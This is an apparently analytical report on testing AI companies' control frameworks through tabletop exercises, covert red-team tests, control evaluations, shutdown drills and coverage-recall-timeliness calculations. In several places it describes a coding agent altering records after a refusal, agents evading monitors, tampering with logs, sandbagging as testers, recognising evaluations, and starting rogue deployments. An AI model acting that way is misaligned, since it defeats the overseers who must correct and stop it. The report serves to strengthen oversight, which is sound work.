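CISA has run two tabletop exercises on AI. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia working through a simulated cyberattack on an AI-enabled system and looking for ways to share information and work together. CISA's definition of an incident included threats to the integrity of an AI system or its data that disrupted the system's behaviour and required intervention. A misbehaving agent might meet that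 definition, but the exercise rehearsed the response to a cyberattack.

In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft of CISA's playbook for collaborating on AI security incidents, according to the agency's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA's account gives the objectives of the exercises but not the participants' results, so outsiders cannot tell which parts of the draft worked.

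RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise is closer to the problem of a misbehaving agent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, each with 11 to 14 people playing the US president's senior national security advisers. The players first learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer systems worldwide. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

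The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter it from further action around Taiwan. If it was a rogue agent, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. In every run, players wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems but doubted the government could. They also wanted a detailed response plan and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

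Attribution is also a problem in the coding agent incident, though on a much smaller scale. The agent may have misread its instructions, an attacker may have stolen its credentials, or an engineer may have granted it access and forgotten to record it. RAND's players looked for "no-regret" measures that would be right whoever was responsible. For the company, these might be suspending the agent's access and preserving the logs. A framework could authorise both before anyone knows the cause.

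Many players also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent. This conclusion deserves less weight, because they reached it on the basis of how widely the agents had already spread, which the RAND team chose when it wrote the scenario.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in which players representing bodies such as the CIA and the Chinese government had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. This is one person's impression, but it matches what RAND's players said.

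European governments have held similar exercises. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed a scenario for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Later, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped much.

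Although this scenario was about criminal misuse, two findings also apply to misbehaving agents. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks. A reviewer who has to ask the agent's own project team whether an entry was authorised is in a similar position.

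These exercises tested how governments would respond, together with companies in CISA's case, but none tested the text of a company's framework. RAND's players could ask for any power or plan they wanted, which was a good way to find out what a plan should contain but not to check an existing one. Smith and colleagues say that later players might receive ready-made playbooks to criticise, which would be closer to testing a framework.

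Companies have good reason to run tabletop exercises themselves. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' safety frameworks took inconsistent approaches to escalation, and that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

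### Playing by the document

A company can turn a tabletop exercise into a test of its framework by adding three rules:

1. Players may use only the powers that the document gives them.
2. A referee decides whether each signal the framework promises would arrive, and when.
3. Evaluators log every improvised step as a gap.

Under the first rule, a reviewer who wants to suspend the agent has to point to the sentence in the rulebook that allows it. The rulebook is the framework plus any internal procedures it refers to, since a company may sensibly keep phone numbers and system names out of a public document.

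If the company has tested how often its monitor catches unauthorised entries and how long it takes, the referee should use those figures. If the company has stated figures without testing them, the referee can use them and note that nobody has checked them. If it has no figures, the organisers should run the exercise twice, once with the monitor raising a flag and once without. The referee should not come from the team that built the monitor.

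Suppose the reviewer says, "I'd ring the woman who looks after the billing database." The idea is sensible, but the framework doesn't mention her. The exercise continues, because stopping at the first gap would hide the others. An evaluator records what the player did, what the document lacked, and what would have happened if the player hadn't thought of it. Evaluators in ordinary exercises also note deviations from the plan, but here each deviation counts against the document, even if it helps contain the incident. Observers should stay silent, because their expertise would be help that the framework doesn't provide.

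Choosing the players can reveal the first gap in the company's framework, which lists so few roles that the organisers may not know whom to invite. For an exercise about the coding agent, they would want the reviewer on duty, the engineer who assigned the task, the owner of the customer records, someone from security, and a manager whose project depends on the agent. The framework's author should not play, because they know what the text was supposed to mean.

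### A script for the coding agent

The script below was invented for this report and does not describe any company's exercise. It shifts the timings in the trace table to a Friday evening, so the agent enters the customer records system at 18:00 and the wrong records go out to customers at 19:00. The exercise runs in real time from 18:40, when the monitor reports, so the players have 20 minutes to prevent the harm.

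| Stage and time | What the players learn | Decision required | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 18:00 | The customer records system has refused the agent access. | What may the agent do next without approval? | Players write their answers separately. The answers agree and cite the same clause. |
| 2. 18:10 | The agent reports that it has finished normally. | Does its work take effect now, or wait? | The framework requires a hold, or a check that does not rely on the agent's report, and a player can say who is responsible for it. |
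| 3. 18:40 | If the referee allows it, a flag arrives: the agent entered the system after the refusal and altered records. | Who takes charge, and what do they stop? | By 18:45, one person has taken charge and ordered the suspension of the agent's access, using a power in the framework. |
| 4. 18:50 | The 19:00 mailing also contains urgent invoices. The most senior manager is on a flight. | Does the mailing go out? | By 18:55, someone with authority under the framework has ordered a hold, and the records' owner confirms that there is time to carry it out. |
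| 5. 19:30 | The engineer thinks the agent misread an error message. Security suspects stolen credentials. The project manager wants the agent back by 20:00. | Who restores the records, and may the agent resume work? | A named person has a tested way to restore the records. The players apply written conditions for lifting the suspension. |

The company's framework would probably fail all five stages. Besides the gaps found in the trace, it doesn't say who can hold a mailing or when a suspended agent may return to service.

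The reviewer could still phone the records' owner, who could use her own administrator rights to stop the mailing at 18:57, so that no customer would receive a wrong record. An ordinary exercise might count this as a success with some lessons for next time. Under the three rules, the evaluators would report that the staff prevented the harm without help from the framework. They would also record that the outcome depended on the reviewer having the right phone number, which another reviewer might not have.

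The pass criteria are conditions that an evaluator can mark true or false. The idea comes from software that Vykopal and colleagues used in 25 cybersecurity exercises between 2024 and 2026 to record when each team met each condition. They found that these conditions were the hardest part for designers, who tend to think in stories and have to learn to ask what happens if the expected action never comes. In this script, if nobody has acted by 19:00, the mailing goes out and the final stage begins with customers already holding the wrong records.

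The organisers should also prepare a version in which the entry was legitimate because an engineer had granted the agent temporary access that afternoon. The players pass the later stages of this version if they find the authorisation and let the agent continue with little delay. A framework that always favours stopping the agent would do well in the original version but badly in this one. Staff may start to ignore a framework that keeps interrupting authorised work.

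Running the script with several teams helps separate problems with the framework from problems with the people. If three teams all stall at 18:50, the framework is the likely cause, but if only one does, that team may need training. A short exercise is feasible to repeat because the players need little preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants for another scenario in RAND's series, about an AI-generated virus.

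### Evidence from real emergencies

The most relevant research on whether exercises work comes from emergency medicine and public health, where real disasters sometimes allow a comparison. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, reviewed 13 studies of exercises for ambulance crews and others who respond to mass casualties. Many of the studies measured several outcomes:

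| Outcome | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Participants' opinion of the exercise | 10 |
| What participants learned | 10 |
| Performance during the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour in real work afterwards | 2 |
| Results for the organisation or system | 3 |

The review includes only one randomised trial, in which 83 paramedic students took a final test a week after the exercise. A trial like this can show that students learned something, but not how an organisation would perform in an emergency.

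*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". Ten of the 15 studies it reviewed described a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Larger collections of exercises have similar limits. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) drew on 31 exercises with American health departments, but its data consisted of participants' self-evaluations, evaluation forms and after-action reports.

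Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed and interviewed healthcare staff who had responded to attacks in 2017, most of them to the Manchester Arena bombing in England, which killed 22 people. Those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. According to Prashanth and colleagues, the study also found that staff used what they had practised and that the health system distributed casualties better.

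This is encouraging, but people can feel prepared without being prepared, and staff who attend exercises may be more capable to begin with. The public inquiry into the bombing was much more critical of the wider response. The Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh's *Manchester* quotes its conclusion that the emergency services' performance was "far below the standard it should have been". Both findings may be right, since the healthcare staff in the study were only part of the response. Many of the same things had gone wrong in earlier incidents, which suggests that identifying a problem is easier than fixing it. A company should therefore run its script again after amending the framework.

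There is reasonable evidence that people learn from tabletop exercises, but very little that performing well in one predicts a good response to a real incident. A framework's failure in an exercise is therefore more informative than its success. If five people with the document open cannot find out who may stop a mailing, the document is unlikely to help them during a real incident on a Friday evening. Even if they find the answer with ten minutes to spare, nobody knows how much of that margin they would have in a real incident.

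### Friendly scenarios and players who know it is a game

A company that writes its own scenario may choose an incident that its framework handles well, perhaps without meaning to. Vykopal and colleagues similarly found that in their exercises, which were mostly for university students, designers who relied on intuition tended to cover topics that interested them rather than the gaps their trainees had. Vykopal and colleagues suggest starting from existing incident reports, and AI companies have had many to choose from in 2026. A company can also ask an outsider to write the scenario, and fix the pass criteria before the players see the scenario.

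Scenarios can also be too hard. If the agents have already spread around the world when the exercise begins, every company's framework will fail, so the result can't be used to compare them. The Friday script is difficult but winnable, because a framework that held the agent's changes for review would prevent the harm even if the players were slow.

The objection that players know it is a game is harder to answer. They expect trouble, they are all in one room, and suspending a fictional agent has no real consequences for them. Mixing in legitimate entries helps, because players can no longer assume that the agent is at fault. Giving the project manager a deadline to defend makes the suspension feel more consequential. Neither change recreates the pressure of halting a real product because of one flag.

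Scoring can also make players defensive. HSEEP recommends an "open, no-fault" setting, where people can more easily admit that they don't know who is in charge. The company should therefore score the framework rather than the players, and its evaluators should record job titles instead of names.

Some artificial features of the exercise make players look worse than they are. Players cannot open the logs to check what happened, and explaining each decision aloud takes time. Measured decision times could therefore be too long or too short, so the company should compare them with its records of how long reviewers take to handle real flags. It could also phone the reviewer without warning at 18:40 on an ordinary Friday and see who answers, although by NIST's definition that would be a test rather than a tabletop exercise.

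## Testing the controls while they run

Answering the questions that a tabletop exercise leaves open requires tests on working systems. Since 2014, financial regulators have had professional testers attack banks' live systems without telling most of the staff who defend them.

### Attacking a bank with its permission

The Bank of England started the practice with its CBEST scheme. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common procedure that national authorities can adopt. Both schemes use threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the bank being tested. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes these tests compulsory for the financial institutions that authorities select, normally at least once every three years.

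In the first stage, scoping, the bank identifies the functions whose failure would do the most harm, such as payments, and the systems that support them. It then sets targets for the testers, such as gaining the ability to approve a transfer. The authority reviews the scope, which makes it harder for the bank to leave out its weakest systems. Only a few people at the bank know that a test is coming.

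Next, a specialist firm investigates who might attack the bank and how those attackers usually work. It turns the results into scenarios, and the bank must select at least three under DORA's rules. TIBER-EU also allows a forward-looking scenario, based on methods that attackers have not yet widely adopted.

The testers then attack the live systems, for at least 12 weeks under DORA. The defenders treat anything they notice as a real attack. The few insiders can halt the test if it endangers the bank's operations. If a control holds the testers up for too long, the insiders can also give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that they can reach the controls further in. The testers record any leg-up in their report so that nobody mistakes their later success for a complete break-in.

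After the attack, the testers and defenders write separate accounts and replay the attack together. For each step, they determine whether the bank's systems recorded the action, whether anyone received an alert and what that person did. A successful attack may have set off alerts that nobody read or no alerts at all, and the bank needs a different fix in each case.

The bank finishes with a remediation plan that sets out the causes, repairs and deadlines. The authority attests that the test followed the rules, but not that the bank passed, because the test has no pass mark.

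Banks keep their individual results confidential, but the Bank of England publishes anonymous summaries of CBEST findings. Recurring weaknesses include poorly managed access rights, insecure settings and inadequate detection. Any checklist would cover these basics, so the summaries support testing controls even after an auditor has approved them. There is little public evidence on whether tested banks later suffer fewer breaches.

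### The same test on a coding agent

Most of this procedure would work for the company with the coding agent. A few managers would choose the target, altering customer records after a refusal, and put dummy records in the live system so that no real customer is harmed. A tester would then act through the agent's own account on an ordinary working day, and the monitor and reviewer would have to respond.

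If the access rule kept the tester out, the managers would grant access anyway, as a leg-up. Otherwise the company would learn nothing about the monitor, the reviewer or the shutdown power. The replay would be particularly useful because agents leave detailed records. The company could match the tester's actions with the monitor's flags and the reviewer's responses, then replace the promised times in its trace table with measured ones.

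Threat intelligence is harder to transfer, because investigators know a lot about how criminals attack banks but the record of misbehaving agents is short. A company can draw on the incidents of 2026 and on a taxonomy such as Google DeepMind's, but it will have to rely more on forward-looking scenarios than a bank does.

A three-year interval would also be far too long for an agent whose model may change several times a year. The company should repeat at least the quick parts of the test whenever it changes the model, the monitor or the agent's permissions.

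If secret tests are frequent, a reviewer who has handled three staged entries may mistake a real fourth one for another test. The company therefore needs a rule that staff treat every flag as real until one of the managers who know about the tests tells them otherwise.

### Control evaluations

Covert tests on live systems are slow and somewhat risky, so a company cannot run hundreds of them. A control evaluation allows many more trials because it runs in a copy of the agent's working environment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says control evaluations measure how well a set of controls prevents a misbehaving agent from causing harm. A red team plays a hostile agent while a blue team runs the defences.

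The blue team sets up the controls, such as a monitor and a rule about which flags go to a person. The red team gets the agent's tools and permissions along with a harmful goal. It usually has an AI model pursue that goal while working on an ordinary task, because a person could not play the agent in hundreds of tasks. The teams also run an honest agent on the same tasks. They measure how often the harm occurred, how often the controls interrupted honest work and how much work the agent completed.

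Without the honest runs, the blue team could get a perfect result by blocking everything. Computing power also matters, since OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to what the monitored activity uses. A company might therefore reasonably prefer a slightly less sensitive monitor that it can run all the time.

A control evaluation doesn't estimate how likely the company's real agent is to misbehave, because the red team provides the hostile behavior. This is mostly an advantage, since the company can find out whether it would stop a hostile agent without first determining whether its own agent is hostile.

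However, the red team may focus so much on concealment that it neglects fast, open misbehaviour. The coding agent's ten-minute change would get past a slow monitor without any concealment, so in some trials the agent should do its damage quickly and openly.

### When a pass means something

Suppose the red team fails in every trial. The company can then conclude that its real agent would also fail, but only if the testers were at least as capable as the agent and the controls work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.

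Capability here includes skill, time and knowledge of the defences. A company can partly make up for less skilful testers by showing them the source code and the monitor's instructions, which the agent may never see. This works less well as agents improve. CSET notes that current control evaluations rely on human-level red teams, which could make it hard to tell when the most advanced agents can get past the controls.

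One response is to use AI models as testers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models, with a large amount of computing power, to attack the boundaries around the environments where it trains and evaluates new models. The models found new weaknesses, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training. Testing of this kind is a much better match for a capable agent than three weeks of work by a few people.

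Unlike most human testers, an AI tester might share the agent's unwanted goals and hold back, and when a weak attack fails, the controls can seem stronger than they are. The company can plant a known weakness and check that the model finds it. This is a useful test of effort, but it cannot prove that the model reports everything. A pass also stops being valid when a more capable agent arrives, even if the controls haven't changed.

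The second condition can fail for ordinary reasons. In real use, the monitor may be missing logs from one system, although they were complete in the test. The reviewer may have 200 flags to read instead of five, and a project team may have chosen more permissive settings than the blue team tested. Rein (2026) warns in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that an adversarial agent might also interfere with the records its overseers rely on. A monitor that did well on intact records could do much worse on altered ones. Rein thinks current models are still relatively bad at concealing what they do, but wants companies to protect their logging and transcript systems as they would any other security-critical system.

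The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. This matters most when the test measures whether a model misbehaves of its own accord, because the model may behave well only while it thinks somebody is checking. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness as one reason that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, summarised in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

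This problem affects control evaluations less, since the red team makes the agent misbehave whatever it believes. But a model playing the hostile agent may still try less hard once it recognises the exercise. The monitor is often an AI model as well, and it may be stricter with a session that looks staged. If the dummy customer in the altered records is called "Test User 1", a flag is weak evidence of how the monitor would treat a real customer's record.

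The company can reduce the problem by building its tests from records of real tasks and changing them as little as possible. It can also use a separate model to try to sort test sessions from real ones. If that model can reliably tell them apart, the company has reason to doubt that its controls will perform in real use as they did in the test.

### Two exercises inside AI companies

Outsiders have begun to test AI companies' controls from within. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff, David Rein, had spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR published. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced recordings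 of agents carrying out covert attacks, which could be used to test a later version of the monitor.

The second exercise, at OpenAI, ran from 21 July to 11 August. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) say they could see the company's internal code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Kaufman works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's staff, and METR published a shorter account in October.

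METR found several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's internal monitoring. It also found that the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the exercise began. OpenAI extended its monitoring to many of those runs in August. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

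Both exercises show that a few weeks of expert attention can reveal weaknesses that a company's own staff had missed or not yet fixed. The exercises are a poor basis for comparing the companies, because Rein, who took part in both, had a colleague for only one and examined only a subset of Anthropic's systems.

The OpenAI exercise also left some of the five test questions open. Rein and Kaufman mainly estimated how much agent activity the monitor covered and asked whether agents could in principle disable or subvert it. This is good evidence about whether a control was in place and could be relied on, but much weaker evidence about whether the person who received a flag would have stopped the agent in time.

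The findings were out of date when they were published, because they describe the system as of 21 July and leave out changes that OpenAI was already making. After a test at a bank, the testers and defenders would replay the attack together, and the authority would receive the remediation plan. For OpenAI, the public has only a list of general findings from July and the company's word that it has fixed the flaws. The obvious next step is a second test, which OpenAI has provisionally agreed to let METR conduct.

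### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers more companies and addresses a broader question. It examines whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored those models.

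METR sorted the evidence as a detective might:

- Means are the harmful actions that the agents are capable of.
- Motive is whether they might attempt such actions.
- Opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed, given the company's safeguards.

The evidence came from published research, the companies' answers, the exercise at Anthropic and METR's tests of the models. A control framework mainly affects opportunity. A company can use the other two categories to decide how good its controls need to be, since a weak monitor is less worrying if the agent could do little damage.

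METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them withstand serious efforts to find and stop them. This reassurance depended on the limits of the models' abilities. METR expected those limits to change substantially within months, so its conclusion is weak evidence about the models that companies use now. It tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

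METR is unusually candid about the limits of its independence. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their private information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

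These concessions probably did not change the main conclusion, which is unfavorable to the industry, but they make the report less useful to someone who wants to know whether a particular company would stop its agent. The most troubling concession allowed a company that expected a bad result to leave without anyone outside learning that it had taken part.

### Shutdown drills

In a shutdown drill, the company stages a reason to stop an agent, carries out the stop on real systems and times each part of the response. For the coding agent, timing should start when the tester alters the dummy records, because that is when the harm begins.

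| Interval | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The unwanted action | A flag from the monitor |
| Decide | The flag | An order to halt |
| Stop | The order | The last output from the model |
| Contain | The last output | The point at which nothing the agent set in motion can do further harm |
| Restore | Containment | Correct data and normal service |

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a figure for the third interval. It describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the system checks its permission and refuses. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions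 temporarily instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

Thirty-five seconds is fast, but it excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do, which can be far longer. Rein links to OpenAI's account of an incident in which its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. The whole response took up to 168 minutes, and 35 seconds is about a third of one percent of that. The timings alone don't show how much of the two and a half hours staff spent deciding and how much they spent carrying out the stop. If they spent most of it deciding, a faster switch would have made little difference.

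OpenAI can shorten the decision by automating it. According to 凤凰网, the monitoring system can pause a job directly or only raise an alert, depending on the risk. A drill should test both routes and time them separately, because a combined average would understate how long the human decisions take.

Stopping the coding agent would not stop the 19:00 mailing. The company also has to hold the mailing, a step that belongs to the fourth interval and may involve a different team.

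To restore its systems, the company must put back the correct customer records and check that it has found every altered one. This requires a clean copy from before the entry and logs that survived the shutdown. The company must also resume the legitimate work it interrupted. If suspending one agent stops 40 others that share its account, staff will learn to hesitate before using the switch. A drill that ends when the agent stops would miss this disruption.

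Control Room shows why recovery deserves its own test. If the system fails, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs connected to it can get no further output until it is working again. This is a sensible design, since disabling the system also disables the agent. But an ordinary fault could halt every frontier research job at OpenAI, and the company would be under great pressure to restart them. In a drill, the company could take the system down for a small group of jobs, confirm that their output stops and time how long a safe restart takes.

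The figure also applies only to Control Room, which covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. OpenAI is extending Control Room to other research, but it uses separate systems for the models it offers to customers. A tester should therefore ask which agents a published shutdown time applies to, how many drills it is based on and whether it is an average or, as at OpenAI, a maximum.

### Access, independence and the right to publish

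Outsiders can run these tests only if a company lets them in. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of examiners who work inside a bank. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR employees use company equipment and can work with internal tools. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

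In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. The arrangement the company announced on 16 November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a non-profit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

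Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz considers close to contract work. The terms for three of the other arrangements are easier to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
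|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Selected models, evaluations, transcripts and safety cases |
| Company's power over the report | Can require some redactions but cannot veto it | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
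| Evaluator's right to explain limits | Can disclose redactions and whether they affected its conclusions | Can explain how redactions and missing confirmations limit its conclusions | Can disclose refused requests and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious obstacle to testing a control framework. A company's own coding agents may run on unreleased models, and outsiders know least about the controls on those. The ban is less of a problem for Transluce's work with OpenAI, which assesses the company's alignment evaluations and not its monitor. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's management will see them.

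Apollo Research is not allowed to publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could exclude the most useful evidence in a test of controls, such as an engineer's remark that nobody reads the flags at weekends. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

On paper, METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest, but its first major report there shows how much redactions can remove. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers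 move faster. That reason is legitimate, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where they might otherwise have checked its evidence.

Evaluators depend on the companies they test mainly for access, and money is a smaller concern. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. However, METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that the need for good working relationships affected how it designed the project and which redactions it resisted. OpenAI can also approve or reject individual Transluce staff. Screening for security and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but it gives OpenAI some influence over who tests it.

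Banks usually pay their testers and keep the results from the public, but their regulator can require a test, review its scope and follow up on the repairs. Even a bank that DORA allows to use its own testers must use outside testers for every third test. AI evaluators can tell the public more than a bank's testers can, but where no law requires the test, an AI company can end the arrangement or refuse a request without a regulator stepping in.

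Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability would help most with unverified repairs. If the evaluators keep their staged entries, a different team can rerun them after the company changes its monitor and check whether the old flaws are gone, even if the company does not let anyone publish what those flaws were.

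## Working out what the test results add up to

Staged entries measure how often the monitor flags a misbehaving agent, and shutdown drills measure how long the response takes. Before a company lets an agent work on customer records, it has to combine figures like these to estimate its chance of stopping a harmful action in time. Multiplying three proportions gives a rough estimate, but the company can easily multiply the wrong numbers or read too much into the result.

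### Three metrics and one probability

Shah and Flynn define coverage as the fraction of agent activity that Google DeepMind monitors, and recall as the fraction of misaligned behaviour that it catches. Their third metric, time to response, is a duration, so a tester has to convert it into a proportion before multiplying it by the other two. The proportion needed here is the share of flagged actions that the company stops or undoes before they do lasting harm, which can be called timeliness. Then:

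chance of stopping a harmful action = coverage × recall × timeliness

Each factor is conditional on the one before:

- Coverage is the probability that the monitor sees the harmful action.
- Recall is the probability that the monitor flags the action, given that it sees it.
- Timeliness is the probability that someone or something stops or undoes the action in time, given that the monitor flags it.

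The conditions prevent double counting. If a company calculated recall over all harmful actions, including those the monitor never saw, multiplying by coverage would count the unseen actions against it twice.

Suppose the company with the coding agent has 95% coverage, 80% recall and 60% timeliness. These inputs are invented for illustration. The chance of stopping one harmful action is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.456, or slightly less than half. Out of 1,000 such actions, the expected results are:

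| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| The monitor does not see the action | 50 |
| The monitor sees it but does not flag it | 190 |
| The monitor flags it, but the response comes too late | 304 |
| The company stops or undoes it in time | 456 |

The table also shows that improving the response to flags would help most. If the company acted in time on every flag, it would stop 76% of harmful actions with the monitor it already has. Perfect recall alone would raise the overall chance of stopping a harmful action to 57%, and perfect coverage alone would raise it to only 48%.

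To calculate timeliness, the company needs a deadline and its individual response times. In the Friday evening script, the flag arrives 20 minutes before the mailing, so timeliness is the share of flags on which staff act within 20 minutes. An average response time isn't enough, because two teams with the same average can differ in timeliness. If one team always takes 15 minutes, its timeliness is 100%. If another takes 5 minutes for half of its flags and 25 minutes for the rest, it also averages 15 minutes, but its timeliness is only 50%.

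Whether a response succeeds depends on how soon the harm becomes permanent. In OpenAI's September incident, the run ended two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the flag. That would be fast enough for harm that takes a day to become permanent, but much too slow for the mailing.

### What published figures add

Companies have published more about coverage than about the other two factors. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor left less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic uncovered. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its frontier models that involved tools.

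With 99.9% coverage and the invented values for recall and timeliness, the chance of stopping a harmful action is only 48%. A company at this level can gain very little from more coverage, and a framework's claim of 99.9% coverage does not show how good its recall and timeliness are, which matter more.

Recall is harder to get from a published document because it depends on which misbehaviour the company tested. Phuong and colleagues suggest measuring it with many kinds of staged attack, then adding evaluations on real traffic. They want recall to be very high for the worst harms and proportionate to the potential damage for others. A company that follows this advice will have several recall figures, and a calculation about stolen customer data should not use the one for minor rule-breaking.

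For systems that block actions automatically, Phuong and colleagues define a different pair of metrics: the share of agent activity that the system covers, and the share of attacks that it correctly blocks. The second metric already includes timeliness, since an attack blocked too late doesn't count. Multiplying by timeliness again would underestimate the control's effectiveness.

### Five attempts

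A misbehaving agent may try more than once. If it makes five attempts, and the company has a 45.6% chance of stopping each one regardless of what happens to the others, two very different statements are true:

- The chance of stopping at least one attempt is 1 − 0.544⁵, or about 95%.
- The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.456⁵, or about 98%.

The company most likely stops two or three of the five attempts. It could truthfully write in its framework that it has a 95% chance of catching an agent that makes repeated attempts, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the agent has a 5% chance of doing harm.

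The 95% is the right figure if the aim is to find out whether a model misbehaves. One confirmed attempt gives the company a reason to investigate the model and perhaps withdraw it everywhere. If the damage from the other attempts is reversible, staff can repair it. The 98% matters more if a single successful attempt would do irreversible damage, as when customer data leaves the company.

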